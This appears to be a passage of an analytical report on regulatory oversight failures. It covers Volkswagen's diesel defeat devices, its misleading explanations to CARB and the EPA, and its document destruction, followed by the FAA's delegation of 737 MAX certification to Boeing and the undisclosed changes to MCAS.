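The regulators had defensible reasons for concentrating on trucks. By the government's estimate, the truck engines' excess emissions equalled the emissions of 65 million cars, and diesels were a tiny part of the car market. An agency with so little capacity for testing would reasonably start with the largest source of pollution. It also had no recent cases of this kind in cars to worry about. The Congressional Research Service's selected list of defeat-device cases contains none against a carmaker between 1998 and 2015.

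That gap is weak evidence that carmakers were behaving well, because the EPA was not running tests that would have caught cheating. The earlier record was also bad. In 1973 Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and Toyota had to remove temperature sensors from new vehicles, and General Motors settled over its Cadillacs in 1995. In June 1998 Honda agreed to spend $267 million to settle charges that it had disabled a device that detects engine misfires in 1.6 million cars, so that drivers would not see a warning light.

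Ford's settlement, also in June 1998, should have worried the EPA most. The agency alleged that Ford had equipped 60,000 Econoline vans with an electronic control strategy that was meant to save fuel and that raised NOx well above the limit at highway speeds. This was essentially the charge against the truck makers, so the EPA knew before it settled with them that the problem extended beyond heavy trucks.

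Limited funds and sensible priorities do not adequately explain why the EPA made no on-road spot checks of diesel cars for so long. Testing every diesel model on the road each year would have been expensive, but spot checks would not. The university team that first measured Volkswagen's excess emissions on the road tested three cars under a contract worth about $69,000. The EPA already had the equipment and a recent example of what to look for.

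### Were the penalties too small to deter?

The penalties averaged about $65 an engine. The EPA estimated in 2002 that bringing one of these engines from its actual emissions of about 6.0 grams down to the new 2.5-gram standard would cost $8,943, including $3,620 for extra fuel over the engine's life. The disputed software saved truck owners fuel, which made the engines easier to sell, and the penalty was small compared with that advantage.

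The full settlement cost the companies much more, roughly $800 an engine. But that figure overstates the punishment, because much of the money went toward developing cleaner engines that they would have needed by 2004 anyway. The companies also kept selling the old engines in the meantime.

What happened next gives some support to the view that the settlements were too lenient. Four of the seven companies later paid further penalties over their engines:

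- Caterpillar paid $2.55 million after the EPA alleged that it had shipped engines without the emission controls fitted to its test engines, according to Transport Topics' *Caterpillar to Pay $2.55 Million for Sales of Engines With Improper Emissions*.
- Detroit Diesel agreed to pay $14 million over engines that, according to the EPA, did not meet the 2010 standards.
- Navistar agreed to pay $52 million in a case over 7,749 engines sold without certificates, as Insurance Journal (2021) reported.
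- Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over engines in nearly one million pickup trucks, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Cummins Inc*.

Only the Cummins case closely resembles the 1998 cases. It also involved alleged defeat devices, and Local News Matters reported that the penalty was the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The later cases show that settling did not keep these companies out of further legal trouble, though nobody knows how they would have behaved if the first penalties had been ten times larger.

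Carmakers could also see that the government settled for far less than the law allowed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department of Justice sued Toyota for $58 billion over environmental violations and accepted a penalty of $34 million, along with other measures. Volkswagen's own fine in 2005 was about three dollars a car. A company with that experience had little reason to expect a ruinous penalty, and even less if it thought regulators would keep testing its cars in the laboratory, where the software worked.

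## False technical explanations to regulators in 2014 and 2015

Volkswagen's software could hide the cars' true emissions only as long as nobody measured them outside the laboratory. In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that West Virginia University researchers had done so and had found NOx far above the limit. CARB and the EPA spent the next eighteen months asking Volkswagen why, and its engineers gave them explanations they knew were false.

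A false technical explanation is an engineering account of a problem, given to a regulator by someone who knows that the real cause is different. An engineer who finds high NOx on the road and blames a steep route or a worn part is making a reasonable guess, which is honest even if it turns out to be wrong. But someone who knows about a defeat device deceives the regulator by giving the same explanation, even if everything they say about steep routes and worn parts is true.

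By 2014 Volkswagen's engineers already had the answer to the regulators' question, having explained the software to their superiors two years earlier.

### Deciding how much to disclose

Engineers at the Volkswagen brand formed a task force to answer the regulators. According to the statement of facts that the company agreed to with the Department of Justice, the supervisors who chose the task force's strategy included the head of engine development for the whole company, his counterpart at the Volkswagen brand, and a supervisor in quality management. They decided to hide the defeat device while appearing to cooperate.

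Some employees discussed the choice openly in emails. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the Michigan office that dealt with US regulators, wrote to a colleague on 2 April 2014 that "it should first be decided whether we are honest", and that if they were not, everything would stay as it was. The FBI agent Ian Dinsmore (2016), in *Text of the criminal complaint charging Volkswagen engineer Oliver Schmidt*, quoted this email and a risk analysis that Schmidt sent on 20 May to the chief executive of Volkswagen's American subsidiary. According to the analysis, the EPA could fine Volkswagen up to $37,500 a car for 500,000 to 600,000 cars, or as much as $22.5 billion. The analysis warned that Volkswagen had to explain the difference between emissions on the road and on the test stand, and added "Intent=penalty!" It also said that changing the engine settings could reduce NOx on the road, but not enough to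 bring the cars within the limits.

Volkswagen therefore had no software repair that would make the cars legal. If it told the truth, it risked an enormous fine and the loss of its American diesel sales, but if regulators believed the fault was innocent, it might face only a recall. The passages Dinsmore quoted do not mention a defeat device, so they do not show that the American chief executive knew about one.

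On 28 April the task force briefed the quality supervisor about the fines Volkswagen might face if regulators discovered the device. On 21 May an employee emailed the brand's head of engine development about a meeting on the risks and the company's options. The head of engine development replied that he was in direct touch with the quality supervisor, and asked the employee to "please treat confidentially" the issue.

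Dinsmore's affidavit is an accusation and relies partly on employees who had made deals with prosecutors. But it also quotes emails written at the time, and Schmidt pleaded guilty in August 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen, 16-CR-20394*.

### Driving patterns and technical faults

On 1 October 2014, Volkswagen employees gave CARB a presentation on the university's results. They attributed the gap between laboratory and road emissions to driving patterns and various technical issues. Real journeys differ from the official test, and a diesel's NOx output depends on how the driver uses the engine, so CARB could not immediately dismiss the explanation.

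Driving patterns were an unlikely explanation, since two of the three cars in the study had emitted up to about 40 times the limit. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) pointed out that a BMW diesel had met the emissions targets in the university's tests. If ordinary driving caused such high readings, the BMW's should have been high too.

The explanation "technical issues" was harder to rule out because it could mean almost anything. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* summarises the indictment of six Volkswagen executives and employees, which alleges that company staff supplied test results, data and presentations to make it look as though "innocent mechanical and technological problems" were to blame. CARB responded with its own tests and increasingly specific questions.

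### The December 2014 recall

Volkswagen then told the regulators that a software problem was causing the high emissions and that a voluntary recall would fix it. It began the recall in December 2014. CARB tested recalled cars in the laboratory and on the road and found only a limited improvement.

Schmidt's analysis in May had given reason to expect that result. The recall may also have delivered the steering check, which Volkswagen added to existing cars in an update around 2014 and described to regulators simply as an improvement. Volkswagen has not said in its admissions that this update was the recall software, but the dates of the files that Contag and colleagues examined are consistent with that. If it was, Volkswagen used a recall meant to fix the excess emissions to improve the device that caused them.

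The recall also gave the company more time. CARB could not judge the repair until it had repaired cars to test, and even a partial improvement could mean that Volkswagen had found the right fault but not fully fixed it.

### Audi's assurance about the larger engine

CARB also told Volkswagen on 27 January 2015 that it would not approve the 2016 3.0-litre diesels until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same emissions problem as the 2.0-litre cars. Audi employees told CARB on 24 March that the 3.0-litre cars did not have the problem, and CARB approved them the next day.

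This was a plain denial, so CARB had no proposed fault to investigate and no repair to test. CARB had made approval conditional on a statement from the company, and Audi's employees could meet that condition by lying.

After the 2.0-litre scandal became public, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) changed its approach and wrote to all manufacturers on 25 September 2015 about screening cars for defeat devices. CARB's *Defeat Device Screening* (2015), a letter to Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche dated 2 November, covered one group of 2014 Audis and one group of 2016 models. The same day, the EPA formally accused the three companies of installing a defeat device in cars with the 3.0-litre engine.

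Volkswagen answered that it had installed no software in these engines "to alter emissions characteristics in a forbidden manner". This denial did not cover software that altered emissions in a manner the company considered legal. Audi then made a series of admissions, each only after regulators had found something or asked about it. On 19 November its representatives admitted to three auxiliary devices that they had never disclosed and, when EPA staff questioned them, conceded that one was a defeat device. The next day the EPA announced that all of Volkswagen's 3.0-litre diesel models were affected (EPA, *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*, 2017). Audi disclosed further elements of two of the devices in May 2016 and conceded in July that elements of two met the definition of a defeat device.

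### Why the explanations lasted so long

CARB could measure how much NOx a car emitted, but the cause was in the engine software, which CARB relied on Volkswagen's engineers to interpret. Contag and colleagues later interpreted the software without the company's help, but they needed leaked Bosch documents to do it.

Delay also made much more work for CARB than for Volkswagen, which went on selling diesels in the meantime. A Volkswagen engineer could think of another possible fault in an afternoon, but CARB had to obtain cars, test them in the laboratory and on the road, and compare the results before it could reject the idea.

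Yacobucci noted that neither the routine tests that manufacturers ran on customers' cars nor the EPA's own surveillance tests had indicated a problem. Those results suggested that the emission controls basically worked, which made Volkswagen's claim of a minor fault seem more plausible than it was.

Volkswagen's apparent cooperation also helped delay enforcement. Refusing to answer questions would have given CARB an obvious reason to act. Instead, Volkswagen attended meetings, supplied data and offered repairs, so CARB always had another answer to check.

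It would be unfair to blame CARB for taking the first answers seriously. A regulator that finds an unexpected result has to ask the manufacturer about it, and cannot treat every wrong guess as a lie. CARB had much less reason to be patient once the recall had failed. By then it had good reason to set a deadline for an explanation that fitted its own measurements.

### The refusal to approve the 2016 models

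The regulators got the truth by threatening not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels for sale. The threat led supervisors in Germany to ask for a briefing, which took place on 27 July 2015.

Accounts differ on how far up the company the problem went. According to the agreed statement of facts, the company-wide and brand heads of engine development attended the briefing, along with others it does not name. The criminal complaint against Schmidt, quoted in CleanTechnica's *FBI Arrests Volkswagen Exec Oliver Schmidt For Conspiracy* (2017), goes further. It alleges that employees assured "executive management" that US regulators did not know about the defeat device, and that management authorised its continued concealment. Jalopnik's *Indictment* describes a chart from that July which listed "indictment?" as a possible result if the company had no explanation to offer.

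Parloff recounts in *How VW Paid $25 Billion for Dieselgate and Got Off Easy* that Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive, summoned Schmidt and a colleague to explain why the regulators were blocking the 2016 models. Winterkorn heard about the gap between laboratory and road emissions, but this does not establish that anyone told him its cause. Volkswagen did not admit the complaint's allegation about executive management in its plea.

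Volkswagen employees concealed the device for a few more weeks. On 5 August two of them met a CARB official in Traverse City, Michigan, and again discussed the emissions without revealing it. Good Morning America reported that the complaint also alleges that Schmidt dismissed the test results as "irregularities" or "abnormalities". On 18 August the two heads of engine development and others approved a script for a meeting with CARB the next day. The script kept the device hidden because they hoped to win approval for the 2016 cars.

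At that meeting, in El Monte, California, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed his instructions and explained that some of the 2.0-litre cars treated their exhaust differently on the laboratory rollers and on the road. On 3 September the brand's head of engine development formally admitted to CARB and the EPA that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but gave the false impression that he had not known about it before. The EPA issued its Notice of Violation on 18 September. The same day, CARB sent the company a letter that listed violations and set a period of 45 business days, according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

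Refusing approval worked because Volkswagen could not sell its new cars while the delay continued. For more than a year before that, every inadequate answer had given the company more time. A carmaker needs new certificates for each model year, so the regulators could stop Volkswagen selling the next year's cars without proving that it had broken the law. They only had to remain unsatisfied with its explanation.

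The same threat had failed with Audi in March, when CARB accepted an assurance. For the 2.0-litre cars, CARB had road measurements that no harmless explanation fitted. The threat was therefore useful mainly because the regulators could check the answer against independent evidence.

The employee's disobedience also matters, because his supervisors had approved a script for continuing to deceive the regulators. It is unclear how long they could have done so. The regulators might have blocked the 2016 cars for months without learning why the emissions were so high.

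### The destruction of documents

As Volkswagen prepared to confess, lawyers at its American subsidiary drew up a litigation hold, an order to preserve documents that might be needed in legal proceedings. An in-house lawyer in Germany was responsible for advising the parent company on US emissions. The agreed statement of facts gives this sequence for 2015:

- **26 August:** The American legal team sent him the text of the hold.
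- **27 August:** He told several engineers that a hold was imminent and that they should check their documents. More than one of them took this to mean that they should delete documents first.
- **31 August:** He repeated the advice at a meeting to prepare the formal admission. Several people then deleted files, including supervisors in the brand's engine development department.
- **1 September:** The parent company issued the hold. At least two employees asked their contacts at the Berlin engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned to delete documents as well.
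- **3 September:** On the day of the admission in California, the company-wide head of engine development obtained a hard drive containing supervisors' emails from his colleague's office. He later asked his assistant to throw it away.
- **15 September:** The lawyer told 30 to 40 employees to keep new data on USB drives and to save only final versions on the company's system, and those only if "necessary".

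"Check your documents" could be innocent advice, but the instruction about USB drives is much harder to defend because it was a reply to an employee who had asked what to do with new documents that might harm the company.

About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. These could have included the best evidence of whether the engineers had lied to CARB or made honest mistakes. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files, and its outside lawyers reported the destruction to prosecutors. The company still pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, which requires intent to keep evidence from an official proceeding but does not require the attempt to succeed.

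## Delegated certification at Boeing

Unlike CARB and the EPA at Volkswagen, the FAA had representatives inside Boeing. Under the ODA program, about 1,500 Boeing employees judged the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Some of them knew important facts about MCAS and did not pass them on.

### From the FAA's designees to Boeing's unit

Before the ODA, the FAA appointed individual engineers, called designated engineering representatives, to examine and test aircraft on its behalf. Some were company employees and others independent consultants. Under the ODA, the FAA authorises the company instead, and the company sets up the unit. Because Boeing had long experience of delegation, the FAA let it choose the unit's members largely on its own. During the 737 MAX project, these members were called authorised representatives.

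| | Designated engineering representative | Authorised representative in Boeing's ODA |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the engineer? | The FAA | Boeing |
| Who oversees the work? | A contact at the FAA | Boeing's ODA managers, whom the FAA audits |
| How does the engineer reach the FAA? | Directly and regularly | Mostly through Boeing managers and advisers |
| Who pays? | The employer or client | Boeing |

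The new structure was intended partly to save time for the FAA's technical experts, who had been fielding many inquiries from Boeing's representatives. Boeing managers and advisers would now filter those inquiries. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that this filtering also kept concerns from reaching the FAA. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the panel reported that representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office only with technical questions about an established method of showing compliance.

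An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the earlier designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. That account may overstate how strict the old system was. The FAA rarely removed designees, and in one case it took more than three years to drop an engineer whose work it had begun to doubt in 1997. Still, the FAA chose the designees itself, and they could raise a concern with their FAA contact without going through a manager.

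### How much of the 737 MAX the FAA delegated

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks. The FAA kept the other 12 and the final decision on the type certificate. These counts come from a timeline by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020), which audits the FAA.

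The total was not unusual for the industry. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, although the two counts may not define an activity the same way. The choice of tasks to delegate is harder to defend. Under the ODA, the FAA was supposed to keep new and safety-critical designs, but the panel found that it delegated safety-critical work that it had first kept, including system safety documents on MCAS. The FAA also let Boeing accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, which set out how the company would show that it met the rules. The panel did not think this was common at other companies.

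The FAA's office for Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. There was one engineer for roughly 60 Boeing representatives, and the engineers also had to make the findings that the FAA had not delegated. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of them new to the field, which gave it an obvious reason to delegate more.

### Approving a design and approving an aircraft

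These tasks all concerned the design of the 737 MAX. Boeing's ODA unit also issued airworthiness certificates, each confirming that a finished aircraft conforms to the approved design and is safe to operate.

A wrong finding on a design affects every aircraft of that type, and an inspector at the end of the production line will pass an aircraft that correctly follows a bad design. A wrong airworthiness certificate affects one aircraft, though a badly run factory can produce many aircraft that should not have been certified. MCAS was a design problem, while the door plug, a panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, was a production problem.

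The approved design of the 737 MAX included an alert that told pilots when the two sensors measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow disagreed. In 2017 a Boeing representative did not tell the FAA that the alert was not working on most of the fleet. Boeing knew about the fault and kept delivering aircraft that did not conform to the approved design.

### The evidence of pressure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its own representatives, and more than 520 replied. Of these, 39% reported undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In answer to another question, 29% said they were concerned about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents blamed the pressure on workload, schedules, and the confusion of serving both as the FAA's representative and as Boeing's technical expert.

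The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which obtained the survey from a whistleblower, writes in one place that the 39% "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they "perceived potential" pressure, which is a weaker claim. If the unit already had about 1,500 members, only a third of them responded, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else felt pressured, about 200 people, or one in seven of those judging Boeing's aircraft for the FAA, thought they had been.

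Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that 97% of the respondents understood the process for reporting undue pressure. Understanding the process is little help to an employee who fears the consequences of using it. Boeing's chief engineer added that the company trained managers in how to treat representatives, and that the FAA had audited the company's response to the survey and agreed with it.

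The FAA already had evidence that the representatives were not independent. By 2015 it was pursuing 13 cases against Boeing over problems ranging from millions of misshapen fasteners to subcontractors falsifying certification records. It had also found that some employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing. In a settlement that December, Boeing paid $12 million, faced up to $24 million more over five years, and agreed that the top two officials in its ODA would not advocate for the company. In 2019 The Washington Post reported that Boeing had failed to meet some of its obligations and that the FAA had not used its power to seek the extra penalties.

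In August 2020 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million, alleging that its managers had pushed representatives to inspect an aircraft that was not ready and had threatened to replace them. The FAA also alleged that Boeing refused to interview a highly qualified ODA manager for a promotion because the manager had reported undue pressure, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020). Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases over the unit's structure and pressure on the unit, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

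In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed another $3.1 million in fines for violations in late 2023 and early 2024. It found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply.

Such cases mostly become known when a representative resists or complains. When a representative gives in to pressure, the signed form looks like any other, so the enforcement record cannot show how often pressure works.

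The problem extended beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by its Democratic staff, drew on seven named engineers and managers. One of them, Richard Kucera of GE Aviation, said he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while he was also responsible for preparing them to pass. The accounts of seven people who came forward cannot establish how common this conflict was, but it came from the job itself and could arise at any company.

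Pressure was only one reason the FAA did not hear about concerns. In several cases examined by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, representatives raised concerns inside Boeing and their colleagues explained them away. No rule required representatives to report concerns to the FAA, so even an honest representative could accept a colleague's reassurance and consider the matter closed.

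Auditors had warned the FAA for years about its oversight of ODAs. In 2011 the DOT inspector general reported that some FAA offices had not dealt effectively with poorly performing ODA staff. In 2015 the inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODAs, and that its inspections often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors. A further audit in February 2021 found 25 engineers and technical project managers overseeing Boeing's unit, almost the same number as before.

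### Does the FAA need Boeing's engineers?

One argument for delegation is that the FAA has far fewer engineers than Boeing. View from the Wing, an aviation blog that supports the practice, puts the FAA's certification engineers at about 400 and Boeing's engineers at 40,000 or more, and argues that the government would have to build a second Boeing to repeat the company's work. Delegation also has a good safety record. American airlines had one passenger fatality between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year, while flying many aircraft that manufacturers' employees had helped to certify.

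These are strong reasons to use Boeing's engineers, but much weaker reasons to let Boeing choose which engineers represent the FAA, manage them in that role, and filter what they tell the agency. The FAA had used manufacturers' engineers for decades while appointing them itself and speaking to them directly.

The FAA also does not have to match Boeing's whole workforce to catch a serious mistake. The Senate report describes an FAA engineer who had warned that the 787's lithium battery was a fire risk without a fireproof enclosure. After battery fires grounded the 787 in 2013, the FAA required a steel containment box vented to the outside, as its engineer had originally proposed. The House report likewise concluded that FAA specialists would probably have seen the danger in MCAS if they had known the details. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the battery case shows that the agency had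 people capable of such judgements.

Keeping a decision inside the government does not guarantee a better one. House investigators found senior FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff responded, so that figure may be too high, but it suggests that the officials above Boeing's representatives faced some of the same pressure.

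View from the Wing also argues that Boeing has the strongest incentive to get safety right, because its failures have cost it tens of billions of dollars. But Boeing had an incentive to avoid such losses before the crashes too. The manager who wants a signature this week has a delivery date to meet, while the consequences of an unsafe aircraft may come years later and fall on somebody else.

### What Congress changed in 2020

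Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but restored parts of the older system and added new checks:

- **Appointment and contact:** The FAA must approve individual members of an ODA unit and assign its own safety advisers to communicate with them.
- **Safety-critical designs:** The FAA may not delegate work on a safety-critical design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will respond.
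- **Changes to old designs:** The FAA must update its rules so that a manufacturer analyses how all the changes to an existing aircraft work together.
- **Retaliation and pressure:** Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gained federal whistleblower protection, and the FAA can impose larger penalties for undue pressure.
- **Safety management:** Manufacturers must have a formal system for finding and controlling risks.

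The first of these changes most directly addresses the weakness of Boeing's ODA, because it gives the FAA a say in who represents it and gives those people someone at the agency to talk to. But Boeing still pays them and decides whether to promote them.

The FAA was slow to carry out parts of the law. It missed a September 2021 deadline for reviewing whether it had enough technical staff. Congress had told it to start work on the safety management rule within 30 days, but the FAA did not issue the rule until April 2024, according to the Department of Transportation.

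### How Boeing lost and regained its authority over finished aircraft

The FAA withdrew parts of Boeing's ODA but never all of it. In November 2019, with the 737 MAX still grounded, it took back the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for that aircraft. It did the same for the 787 in February 2022 because of production defects. FAA officials tried to return the authority in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the DOT inspector general later found that the officials had no objective criteria for doing so, that problems on the 737 were increasing, and that the case for the 787 rested on three inspections.

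The door plug blew out five months later and ended that attempt. Boeing had delivered the aircraft on 31 October 2023, when the FAA was issuing every 737 MAX certificate itself. Supporters of delegation can fairly point out that FAA certification had not kept a defective aircraft out of service. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed both Boeing, for poor supervision of its factories and their safety, and the FAA, for ineffective inspections and audits.

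In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reported that the FAA did not use data to decide where to audit and had not designed its audits to assess production comprehensively. The inspector general made 16 recommendations.

The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025. On 29 September, less than three weeks after proposing the fines over pressure on a unit member, it let Boeing issue certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) announced that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whichever side issued the certificates. It returned full authority to certify finished aircraft of both types to Boeing from 20 July.

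### What the eight-month comparison can show

Alternating weeks was a sensible method because both sides checked Boeing's production over the same months, so a general change in the quality of the company's work would have affected both sets of results. If Boeing's inspectors had been letting through faults that the FAA's inspectors reported, the two sets of results should have differed. The comparison is therefore evidence that Boeing's unit was not obviously more lenient than the FAA's inspectors during those months.

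Boeing also knew about the trial and badly wanted to pass it, so its representatives had good reason to be strict and its managers had good reason not to interfere. That may not last now that Boeing issues all the routine certificates and there are no longer weeks of FAA-issued certificates to compare with its own. The FAA did not say in its announcement how many aircraft or faults were involved, or how close the results had to be to count as comparable.

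A more basic limit is that both teams could miss many defects and still get similar results. If each aircraft leaves the line with ten defects and each team finds six, the results match, but four defects remain on every aircraft. To learn how many each team missed, the FAA would need both teams to inspect the same aircraft independently, or a third team to take some aircraft apart. This matters because the FAA's own inspections, the standard for the comparison, had recently failed to prevent the door plug accident.

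The FAA's better argument for letting Boeing issue certificates again is that government inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they may catch a fault before it reaches a finished aircraft. That could make flying safer even if Boeing's final inspections are no better than the government's. The benefit depends on whether the FAA has fixed the audits that the inspector general criticised in 2024.

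The comparison covered production only, and Boeing's regained authority does not let it approve new designs. The FAA kept the decision on the next two versions of the aircraft, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, after requiring changes including an enhanced angle-of-attack sensor, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). CAPA describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act. Its certification is a more relevant test of the reforms than the eight months of alternating inspections, because the failure behind the two crashes was in approving a design. Boeing had 1,555 orders for the MAX 10 by then, so its representatives still faced heavy commercial pressure.

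## What the FAA was not told about MCAS

Boeing employees mentioned MCAS to the FAA in briefings and documents, and FAA staff watched it work in test flights. But some officials never learned that Boeing had greatly expanded the system. Apparently nobody at the agency learned that a Boeing test pilot had reacted too slowly to it in a simulator, with results he called catastrophic.

These omissions matter if the missing facts were material. In securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For an aircraft, the equivalent test is whether the fact could reasonably have changed what the FAA approved or required.

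### Why the 737 MAX needed MCAS

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The old engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. Applying thrust when the 737 MAX's nose was high tended to push it higher. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken as they pulled it back, although the rules call for a smooth response. Boeing first considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they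 did not solve the problem. It then added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors near the nose, alternating between them from flight to flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS could push the nose down even though the plane was flying normally. The sensors were known to be fragile, and birds and airport equipment sometimes hit them.

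Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the controls.

### How MCAS grew

In March 2016, a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing's test pilots found that the 737 MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing expanded MCAS to fix this. The stabiliser has less effect at these speeds, so MCAS had to move it further.

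| | Original design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest stabiliser movement per activation | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Speeds at which it could activate | High | High and low |
| Angle-of-attack sensors used at a time | One | One |

MCAS could now move the stabilizer more than four times as far each time it activated. The original version activated only if it also detected a high G-force, the extra load that people on board feel in a tight turn. Slow flight near a stall does not produce that load, so at low speeds MCAS had to rely on the angle of attack alone. It still took that reading from a single sensor, and the two changes made a fault in that sensor much more dangerous.

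MCAS could also act repeatedly. If a pilot countered it with the trim switches, MCAS reset, and a faulty sensor could set it off again. The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft. Investigators of the Lion Air crash found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two uncorrected activations. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian Airlines flight.

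### The safety assessment

Boeing assumed that pilots would treat a mistaken activation of MCAS as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the tail's electric motor keeps running. FAA guidance was based on pilots recognising this fault and dealing with it within four seconds. Boeing therefore rated the failure as no worse than hazardous, one step below catastrophic, and decided MCAS did not need a second sensor.

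Boeing's preliminary safety assessment described the original MCAS. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing did not update that assessment or its certification plans to cover MCAS's expansion to low speeds, so an FAA engineer who relied on those documents would have been judging the earlier system.

The FAA could have examined the later documents more closely. Boeing submitted its analysis of the stabiliser in November 2016. The FAA accepted it the next month and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 the FAA rejected a second safety analysis because it contained errors, but at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the agency found that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment.

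The National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond if a failed sensor triggered MCAS along with a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Its simulator tests were therefore easier than the emergency the two crews faced.

In November 2012 a Boeing engineer reported on the easier tests, simulator trials in which the stabiliser ran away during a tight turn. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds to reach the switch that cut power to the stabiliser, and found the result catastrophic because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. The FAA uses "catastrophic" for failures expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft.

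The engineer asked his colleagues whether to classify the failure as hazardous, assuming trained pilots would respond quickly, or catastrophic, assuming some would not. Boeing chose hazardous. It recorded the slow reaction in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, and at least four of its FAA representatives worked on the document or received copies. Boeing found no record that anyone had shared it with the FAA.

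The simulator result was clearly material because FAA guidance says that no single failed part should cause a catastrophe. A catastrophic rating would have given the agency a strong reason to require a second sensor. The test was also valuable evidence because it contradicted the FAA's four-second guidance, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support. Boeing could still point to that guidance, and one slow pilot in a simulator does not prove that airline pilots would usually fail.

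After March 2016, Boeing kept repeating the result in almost the same words, even though the trials dated from the original design. Boeing had even more reason to worry about pilots reacting slowly once MCAS could move the tail further.

### The training decision

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much extra training pilots of the older 737 needed before flying the 737 MAX. It worked separately from the engineers who judged the design. Training requirements ranged from Level A, which could mean reading a bulletin, to Level E, which meant time in a full simulator or an aircraft. Boeing wanted no more than 16 hours at Level B, which airlines could provide through lectures, videos or computer courses.

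Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of simulator training for every pilot, and Boeing had agreed to cut the price of Southwest Airlines' 737 MAXs by $1 million each if the pilots needed it. On 200 aircraft, that would have come to $200 million.

In May 2013 Michael Teal, the 737 MAX's chief project engineer, listed training among 14 open risks to the programme and mentioned an autopilot change that MCAS required. The same month, a group of Boeing employees discussing how to describe MCAS worried that emphasising it as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moved the stabiliser. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed.

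Describing MCAS as part of Speed Trim was technically true but misleading, because MCAS moved the stabiliser faster and for a different purpose. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not review MCAS in more detail partly because Boeing presented it as a modification that would rarely activate.

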